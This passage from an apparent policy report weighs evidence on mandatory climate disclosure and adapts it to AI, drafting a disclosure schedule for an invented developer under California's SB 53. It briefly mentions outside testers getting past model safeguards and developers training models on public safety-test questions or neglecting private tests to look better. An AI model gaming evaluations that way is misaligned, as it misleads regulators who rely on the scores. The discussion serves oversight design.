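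The result does not seem to have come from high-quality reports. French authorities found that only half of the 48 largest institutions published at least something on every required subject. Perhaps investors sold their most embarrassing holdings to have less to explain, a motive that would not depend on whether anyone read the rest of the report.

Companies do not always report their emissions when the law requires it. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only half of the French companies covered by an older emissions law filed any reports between 2014 and 2021. When compliance is weak, the measured effect of a rule is smaller than the effect of disclosure itself. If half the covered companies report and cut their emissions by 8%, while the other half ignore the law and cut nothing, a comparison of all covered companies with uncovered ones will show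 a cut of about 4%.

### Share prices and trading

Disclosure could also help investors without changing what companies do. One sign of this would be better *liquidity*, which is how easily people can trade a share without moving its price. A dealer who suspects that some customers know more than she does might protect herself by buying a share at $9.80 and selling it at $10.20. Better public information lets her buy at, say, $9.95 and sell at $10.05, so investors pay less to trade.

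*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner, Tang and Zhong, 2024) found that shares became more liquid after countries made environmental, social and governance reporting compulsory. The effect was strongest where governments imposed the rule themselves and did not let companies opt out by giving a reason. But countries choose when to adopt such rules, and may make other improvements to their stock markets at the same time that could also raise liquidity. The study also covers many kinds of report, so it cannot show which disclosures helped.

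Investors say they want climate disclosure. In *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors* (2023), Emirhan Ilhan and colleagues surveyed 439 institutional investors, and 79% considered climate reporting at least as important as financial reporting. People who care about climate change were probably more willing to answer. But the researchers also found that companies with more climate-conscious shareholders disclosed more, and that after Article 173 took effect, French investors' demand for disclosure influenced the companies they owned.

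Other researchers use *event studies*, which measure how share prices move when news arrives. If the market rises by 1% and a company that normally follows it falls by 1%, its *abnormal return* is −2%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* found that, around the time of the British disclosure duty, companies with low emissions for their industry had positive abnormal returns and those with high emissions had negative ones. When the American data came out in 2012, Tomar found no clear difference in how the shares of high and low emitters moved.

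*Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites a 2014 estimate by Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz that each additional thousand tonnes of disclosed emissions is associated with a $212,000 lower market value. But the companies disclosed their emissions voluntarily, and those with high emissions may have been worth less for other reasons, so the estimate does not show how a disclosure rule would affect market value.

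The evidence on narrative disclosure is thinner and less consistent. Hejrani found that after 2017, TCFD supporters whose annual reports added more about climate change had higher abnormal returns in the three days around filing. Added text on governance and on strategy each showed the same pattern, but companies that did not support the TCFD showed no such pattern. Other researchers have called this kind of text "cheap talk". The climate text may not explain the returns, because annual reports contain hundreds of pages of other news and companies with good results may also have more to say about their climate plans. Demers and colleagues (2024), whose work Hejrani discusses, looked at TCFD-style answers to CDP's questionnaire and found little sign that investors took companies' estimates of climate costs seriously.

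The SEC climate rule and the CSRD are poor subjects for event studies. When the SEC adopted its rule on 6 March 2024, investors learned both that it would require some disclosures and that it had dropped others, such as Scope 3. A rise in oil companies' shares that day could have meant that investors liked the rule or that they were relieved it was so weak. The EU negotiated the CSRD in public over many months, so its final approval was no surprise. The closest useful evidence is about the CSRD's predecessor, a 2014 directive on non-financial reporting. Jody Grewal, Edward Riedl and George Serafeim found that affected companies' shares fell by about 0.8% on average around the events leading to its adoption. The fall was smaller for companies that already performed well or disclosed more. This suggests that investors expected the directive to cost companies something, but it cannot show whether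 the reports were worth the cost once they appeared.

### Newer evidence and large gaps

Studies of other countries mostly support the finding that reported emissions fall. *Navigating Emission Reduction* found that Chinese companies under a disclosure rule cut both their emissions and their carbon intensity relative to similar companies, though some of its figures are estimates from a data provider. In *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a 2026 conference paper, Tan, Luo and Su reported cuts in Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions across many countries, with results that depended on each country's institutions. They take the Scope 3 result as a sign that companies did not simply push emissions onto their suppliers, but Scope 3 figures are not reliable enough to confirm this.

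Requiring disclosure could shift emissions to suppliers in places with weaker rules. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) shows how this can happen in a theoretical model where companies can make goods themselves or outsource production, and disclosure rules vary by place. For example, a manufacturer that closes its own furnace and buys the same steel from abroad will report lower Scope 1 emissions without reducing total emissions. The possible scale is large. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites CDP's estimate that companies' Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times their Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined.

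None of these studies covers the regimes that most drafters want to copy. The ISSB standards and the CSRD are too recent for good evidence on emissions, and no company ever reported under the SEC climate rule. The British and American studies concern one kind of figure, which companies already knew how to calculate. No comparable study shows that describing board oversight or publishing a scenario analysis makes a company safer.

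Carney's original hope, that disclosure would help prevent a financial crisis, is even harder to test. Researchers can compare thousands of factories, but there is only one global financial system, and nobody can observe the same decade without disclosure. The absence of a climate-related crash since 2017 is very weak evidence that disclosure helped, because there might not have been a crash without it either.

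### Which of these mechanisms could work for AI

Disclosure that lets AI developers compare themselves with rivals looks promising. Suppose one developer learns that outside testers get past its safeguards in 10% of attempts, and a competitor's in 2%. Its engineers now know that a better result is possible, and its managers will find it awkward to ask for more time. The figures have to be detailed and comparable, as they were for American furnaces. Long descriptions of a company's safety culture would not help much. Publishing detailed measures of what models can do also carries a risk that climate reporting did not, because rivals may compete to match the capabilities as well as the safeguards.

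Putting scattered facts in a prominent place could also help. The closest precedent is a mine-safety rule. Since 2010, American companies that file with the SEC have had to include their mines' safety records in their filings, although these records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with those of other owners and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. AI incidents are more like mining injuries than carbon emissions, because people can often identify what went wrong and prevent the next one. AI developers' safety information is also spread over many documents that few investors read.

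Fear of legislation should affect AI companies at least as much as it affects factories, since governments are still deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies. But a company can respond by lobbying instead of improving its safeguards.

Selling shares is the least promising way for disclosure to influence AI developers. French investors could drop coal companies because they had many other investments to choose from. A frontier AI developer raises money from a few backers who want it to grow quickly, and many of them would gladly buy more shares.

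The power plant example shows the risk of exemptions. A developer that must report on models above a computing threshold could train one just below it. If the rule covers only publicly released models, the developer could keep its riskiest work on models that only its own staff use. Figures for the reported models would then improve, and the regulator might conclude that the rule was working. To check, the regulator needs figures for everything a company does, including the parts that are exempt from publication.

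### Planning the evaluation before an AI rule starts

Factories in the American emissions programme measured their emissions for two years before the public saw any figures, which happened to let researchers compare the same sites before and after publication. An AI regulator should plan for such a comparison, and could do so by collecting reports in confidence for a year before publishing them. Two years would be better for statistics but is a long time in AI. The regulator should act at once on anything dangerous it finds, even before publication.

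| What to collect from the start | What it would help to rule out |
|---|---|
| Incidents, under one fixed definition | A trend that began before the rule |
| Hours spent looking for incidents, and the share of use that the company monitors | A change in the count that comes only from looking more or less |
| The same figures for exempt models and for models in internal use | Risk moving to where nobody reports |
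| Results of a secret test that an outside body runs on every model | Better-looking reports without safer models |
| Dates of new laws, lawsuits and major model releases | Other causes of the change |
| Spending on new safeguards, and any delays to products | Cuts in risk that cost more than they are worth |

Checking how hard companies look for incidents matters most. A good reporting rule could easily double the number of reported incidents in its first year, because staff would start to record problems they used to ignore. Critics would say that the rule had made AI more dangerous. If the regulator knew that monitoring had also doubled, it could explain that companies may simply be finding more of the incidents that occur.

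The regulator also needs a comparison group. Among ordinary users of AI, such as the 2,000 hospitals, banks and power companies in the earlier cost example, it could randomly choose half to start publishing a year before the rest. Both halves would count incidents in the same way from the beginning. If each organisation averages four incidents a year, the half not yet publishing would have about 4,000. If publishing cut incidents by 8%, the other half would have 320 fewer. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 90, and rarely one as large as 320. In practice, one faulty model might cause incidents at many hospitals at once, so the real test would be less precise.

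This design would not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. If each group had five developers with about four incidents each, the groups would have about 20 incidents apiece, and their totals would typically differ by about 6 by chance. A rule that cut incidents by a third would prevent only about 7, so it could easily appear to do nothing.

A better approach is to publish only some of the results, chosen at random. Suppose an outside body runs 20 safety tests on every model, none of them sensitive enough to help an attacker. The regulator picks ten of the tests at random, publishes every developer's results on those, and gives each developer its other ten results privately. If scores on the published tests improve by 15 points over the next year and scores on the private ones improve by 9, publication probably accounts for about 6 points. Both sets of scores come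 from the same developers and engineers, working under the same laws, which rules out most other explanations. The tests would need fresh questions each time, or developers might train their models on the old ones. A developer might also neglect the private tests to do well on the public ones. This would be another form of the power-plant problem, and a fall in the private scores would be a sign of it.

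No study design can show directly whether a rule prevents catastrophes. If ten developers each had a 0.2% yearly risk of disaster, as in the earlier example, the world could expect about one disaster every 50 years. Halving the risk would make it one every 100 years, and the difference would take centuries to show in the data. The regulator therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses, failed safeguards and stolen passwords, and on expert judgment about how closely these events are related to the worst outcomes.

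An AI law should also require the regulator to collect the figures and fund the work for at least five years, even if a later government decides to stop publishing them. The effect of disclosure in Britain seemed to fade after about two years, which nobody would have noticed if the factory data had stopped in 2015. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, warn that a proposed federal rule would in effect end the American emissions programme, which collects data from more than 8,000 sites.

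## Adapting the model to AI: where it differs, and a worked draft

A cement works changes little from one year to the next, so economists could study the American emissions programme years after it began. AI models change much faster, and this is one of several differences that affect how a disclosure rule should work. Most are smaller than they first appear, but each calls for some change to the climate-disclosure model.

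### Reports that come too late

Suppose a developer released a model on 1 January 2026. It would typically file its annual report for calendar year 2026 in March 2027, as in an example in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*, so investors might first read about the model 14 months after its release. A developer that releases a model every four months would have released three more by then.

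| Where the model could first appear | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | March 2027 | 14 months |
| Half-yearly report, if the SEC allows them | August 2026 | 7 months |
| Quarterly report | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Report at release, under California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 or earlier | None |

Quarterly reports mostly cover finances and might not describe the model at all. They may also become rarer. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies file half-yearly reports instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026).

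California avoids the delay by requiring a report no later than the model's release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results in that report. If they materially change their safety framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Annual reports are still useful for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how executives are paid. Very fast reporting also has a drawback, because in the first few days after an incident a company often does not yet know what happened. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The SB 53 deadline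 shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and developers can amend a report as they learn more. Climate regimes could have required event reports too, for example when a flood closes a factory. The need for speed is therefore a reason to add incident reports while keeping annual ones.

Event reports also have political opponents. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow its cybersecurity rules, including the incident report that the AI Disclosures Project wants to copy. According to freewritings.law, they argued that the annual cyber section puts too much weight on a single risk. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they asked for the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States. Banks could make the same complaint about an AI section with some justification,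 since AI is one of many risks they face. The complaint would be much weaker from a company whose main product is AI.

### A few developers, some of them private

Standard-setters wrote the climate rules for thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models. A regulator can read every report from so few developers and question each one directly, so it depends less on investors to read the reports.

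Securities law does not reach all AI developers. OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026 and had postponed its share sale until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had already said the company would not rush to go public. A company valued at more than a trillion dollars could therefore have no duty to publish an annual report.

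But this gap is closing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion. SpaceX, another of the companies that agreed to the White House's plan for outside auditors, went public in June.

Fossil fuel production is also more concentrated than long climate reporting lists suggest. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil carbon emissions in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier. Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions* reports that governments own 17 of the 20 largest. Many of the biggest emitters therefore face little pressure from private investors either.

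The comparison is imperfect because these figures cover the fuel each company produced, most of which its customers burned. An oil company cannot take back petrol it has sold, but an AI developer that runs its model on computers it controls can withdraw the model within hours, so a warning to a single developer can do more good. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot withdraw the model this way.

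A reporting duty attached to the model, like California's, would still apply if a developer delayed going public or a buyer took it private.

### Facts that help rivals and attackers

A description of how testers got past an AI model's safeguards could help a criminal do the same, and details of a new training method could help a competitor catch up, whereas a company's emissions figure doesn't help anyone pollute.

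SB 53 deals with this by sending different information to different readers.

| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and report at release | The public, with redactions |
| Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office, which can share them with other officials |
| Risks from models in internal use, normally every three months | Staff of that office who need to know |
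| Yearly summary of incidents, without company names | The legislature |

Before officials share an incident report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Leaving out company names may do little to hide them when there are so few developers. If the summary mentions one stolen model and newspapers have reported one theft, readers will know whose it was. To avoid this, the office may make the summary too vague to be useful.

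Climate regulators have also had to protect secrets. After factories objected that rivals could work out their production from the data, the EPA postponed collecting some of the figures behind their emissions totals but still published the totals. AI developers could often do something similar. For example, they could report that outsiders got past their filters in 3 of 200 attempts without describing the three that worked.

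The greater danger is that companies will label embarrassing facts as secrets. METR's readers, for example, had to trust its account of what Anthropic had redacted. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, so far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law does not require anyone to read the original, so a drafter should give that job to a regulator.

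### How much the experts know

Climate reporting rests on physics that scientists have studied for more than a century. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A company and whoever checks its report can both rely on this figure without having their own view of the science.

The International AI Safety Report reviews a much younger field than climate science. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, and by October its writers were publishing interim updates because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while the AI report's writers have the final say over their text. This makes the AI report faster to produce, but governments have committed themselves less firmly to its findings.

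An individual company can learn less from climate science than this contrast implies. The IPCC's likely range for the warming caused by a trillion tonnes of CO2 is 0.27°C to 0.63°C. To estimate what climate change will cost one of its factories, a company also needs local flood maps and a guess about future taxes. Many AI disclosures, however, require no scientific theory. A hospital can report that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose without understanding why the model did so.

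AI has no equivalent of the emission factor, and nobody can reliably convert a model's score on a hacking test into dollars of damage. An AI disclosure rule should therefore require companies to report the raw result and the test conditions, and leave the interpretation to readers.

It should also let a regulator replace outdated tests and thresholds. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a covered model. Legislators removed that power before passing the bill, so the state would need a new law to change its computing threshold.

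### Harms that do not add up

Emissions from different companies add together. If ten companies emit the same amount and nine of them cut their emissions in half, those cuts lower the total by 45%, whatever the tenth company does.

AI misuse can work very differently. Suppose nine developers' models each answer a dangerous request 2% of the time and a tenth developer's model answers it 20% of the time. A criminal tries the request once on each model, and the attempts are independent.

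| | Chance that at least one model answers |
|---|---|
| At the start: 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.8 | 33% |
| Nine careful developers improve from 2% to 0.1%: 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.8 | 21% |
| Only the careless developer improves, from 20% to 2%: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18% |

The careless developer can reduce the danger more by becoming average than the other nine can by becoming almost perfect. An industry average would hide this, so a rule should require separate figures for each developer and should not exempt a developer just because it is small.

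Some climate losses come from single events, and some AI harms can be added up. In 2018 a power line belonging to the Californian utility PG&E started a fire, in unusually dry conditions, that killed 85 people. Two months later the company filed for bankruptcy. That fire dominated its climate losses, and investors could not have foreseen it from the company's emissions figures. In AI, if biased software wrongly refuses 200 loans at each of 50 banks, 10,000 people are harmed, and a count is a sensible way to report it. A drafter needs to require counts for harms of this kind and individual reports for the rare failures that could outweigh everything else.

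### A draft schedule for an invented developer

Larkfield is an imaginary private company with $2 billion in annual sales. It trains models above California's computing threshold, and 5,000 businesses pay to use them. One of its 400 suppliers provides the AI model that screens Larkfield's users for criminal activity. The schedule below assumes a legislature has passed a new statute, because several items go beyond what the SEC now thinks it can require.

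*Illustrative disclosure schedule for Larkfield, first draft*

| Item | Main readers | Materiality test | Deadline | Public | Confidential | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious incidents | Regulator, public | Fixed list of events | 24 hours if lives are at risk, otherwise 15 days | Date and type of each incident at Larkfield or its customers | How it happened | Regulator, using system logs |
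| 2. Evaluation results | Regulator, customers, researchers | Fixed list of dangers | Before release or wide internal use | Whether tests found a significant risk | Test questions and successful attacks | Outside evaluator |
| 3. Board oversight | Investors | None; always required | Yearly | How the board oversees AI risk | Board minutes | Financial auditor |
| 4. Outside-model dependence | Investors, financial regulators | Financial | Yearly, and within 15 days of losing a main supplier | Share of sales at risk, and all suppliers' answers to a safety questionnaire | Suppliers' names | Financial auditor |
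| 5. Mitigation plans | Regulator, public | Impact | Yearly, and within 30 days of a material change | How strategy should change as models become more dangerous | Security details | Outside evaluator |
| 6. Loss scenarios | Investors, insurers | Financial or impact | Yearly | Chance and likely cost of a disaster involving the next model | Calculations | Regulator |

The draft's list of serious incidents is deliberately broader than California's. SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied Larkfield's weights but had not yet used them, Larkfield might not have to tell the state. The draft would require Larkfield to report the theft within 15 days, while officials could still warn likely victims.

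The last column also goes further than California's law. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement was to start in 2030, to give what the analysis called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, but legislators removed it. The law they passed requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require it to use any.

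### Testing the draft against a speech challenge

In its November decision, the Ninth Circuit was much more willing to let a government require companies to disclose facts about their own operations than forecasts and opinions. By that standard, the draft has four problems.

Item 1 makes Larkfield report on its customers' conduct as well as its own. Under Item 2, Larkfield reports whether tests found a "significant" risk, which is partly a matter of opinion. An easy fix is to ask for the score, the test conditions and any threshold that Larkfield set in advance.

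Item 5 requires Larkfield to explain what its strategy should be. The revised version should instead require it to publish the safety plan it already uses, or to state that it has none. Larkfield can then list which of last year's promised measures it has finished. A court could still object, but the company would no longer have to produce an opinion for the regulator.

Item 6 is the hardest to save. Making the forecast confidential would not be enough, since the Ninth Circuit has held that the First Amendment also covers assessments that only the government reads. It would be better for Larkfield to report facts and for the regulator to do the forecasting. Suppose the regulator's scenario is a cyberattack using Larkfield's model that causes $5 billion of damage. Larkfield reports that it has $1.2 billion in cash and $300 million of insurance. Even if a court held Larkfield liable for all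 the damage, victims could still be about $3.5 billion short unless the company sold assets or raised more money. The regulator can publish that estimate under its own name. Insurers and legislators would learn more from it than from Larkfield's guess about the probability of a disaster, which nobody could check.

### Testing it for boilerplate

One way to test an item is to write the laziest answer that complies with it. For item 3, Larkfield could write that "the board regularly reviews AI risks with senior management", which would be true of almost any technology company.

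The revised item should require companies to disclose how many board meetings discussed a specific model, who has the power to stop a release and how often they used it. Larkfield might then have to report that its board discussed model risks at two of its eight meetings and the safety committee delayed one release by 19 days. These facts would not prove that the board did its job well, but a competitor could not copy them into its own report.

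Legislators can introduce boilerplate themselves. The version history of SB 53 shows that an earlier draft required developers to describe "in specific detail" the tests they used to assess catastrophic risks. Under the final law, they must describe how they "approach" ten subjects, including testing thresholds and cybersecurity, which a developer could do without giving any numbers.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of only 2.7 distinct sentences about AI risk per company in 2024 filings, but longer disclosures would not necessarily be better. The paper also describes earlier research on cybersecurity disclosures, which grew longer after the SEC issued guidance, though researchers disagreed about whether they had improved.

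### Testing it for supplier burden

Item 4 would make Larkfield send a safety questionnaire to all 400 suppliers, including its caterers. This would cost the suppliers about €221,000 in total, at the €552 per request that EFRAG's consultants estimated for the CSRD. Only one supplier provides a model that Larkfield depends on. Larkfield's own records already contain most of what readers need: what the contract allows, which products would stop without the model, and how long a test switch to a backup took. The revised item therefore requires no questionnaires.

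The burden in item 1 is larger and less obvious. To be sure of finding every incident at its 5,000 customers, Larkfield would have to ask all of them. At the same price, that would cost €2.76 million a year, and most would reply that nothing had happened. SB 53 avoids this because its deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. It also gives the public a way to report incidents to the state, which could help a patient or bank customer whom the developer would never hear from.

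A rule that requires a company to disclose only what it discovers also gives the company a reason not to look, so Larkfield should publish what share of its models' use it monitors.

### The revised schedule

The readers, deadlines and checkers can mostly stay as they were. The contents of all six items change.

*Illustrative disclosure schedule for Larkfield, revised contents*

| Item | Public | Confidential |
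|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious incidents | Date, type and duration of each incident that Larkfield discovers or a customer reports to it; share of use it monitors | How the incident happened; customers' names |
| 2. Evaluation results | Score, date, test conditions and tester for each danger; any threshold set in advance | Test questions, successful attacks and any score that would help an attacker |
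| 3. Board oversight | Meetings that discussed a specific model; who can stop a release and how often they did | Minutes |
| 4. Outside-model dependence | Share of sales that would stop without each outside model; time taken to switch in the last test | Supplier's name, if the contract requires secrecy |
| 5. Mitigation plans | The plan now in use, or a statement that there is none; which promised measures are finished or late | Security details |
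| 6. Loss scenarios | The regulator's own estimate | Larkfield's cash, insurance and sales by model |

If Larkfield moved anything from the public column to the confidential one, it would have to publish what kind of information it withheld and why, and the regulator would read the original. The requirement to publish a few of these facts may still be hard to defend in court. For example, Larkfield could argue that a low score on a badly designed test misleads its customers, so the statute should let it publish a short reply beside the score.

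The main loss in the revision is that none of the six items now requires Larkfield to tell the public how dangerous it thinks its next model will be. Its staff may know this better than anyone outside the company. SB 53 offers a partial substitute. It protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company. A regulator that reads Larkfield's confidential figures and also hears from its worried engineers would have a better basis for a forecast than it would with either source alone.
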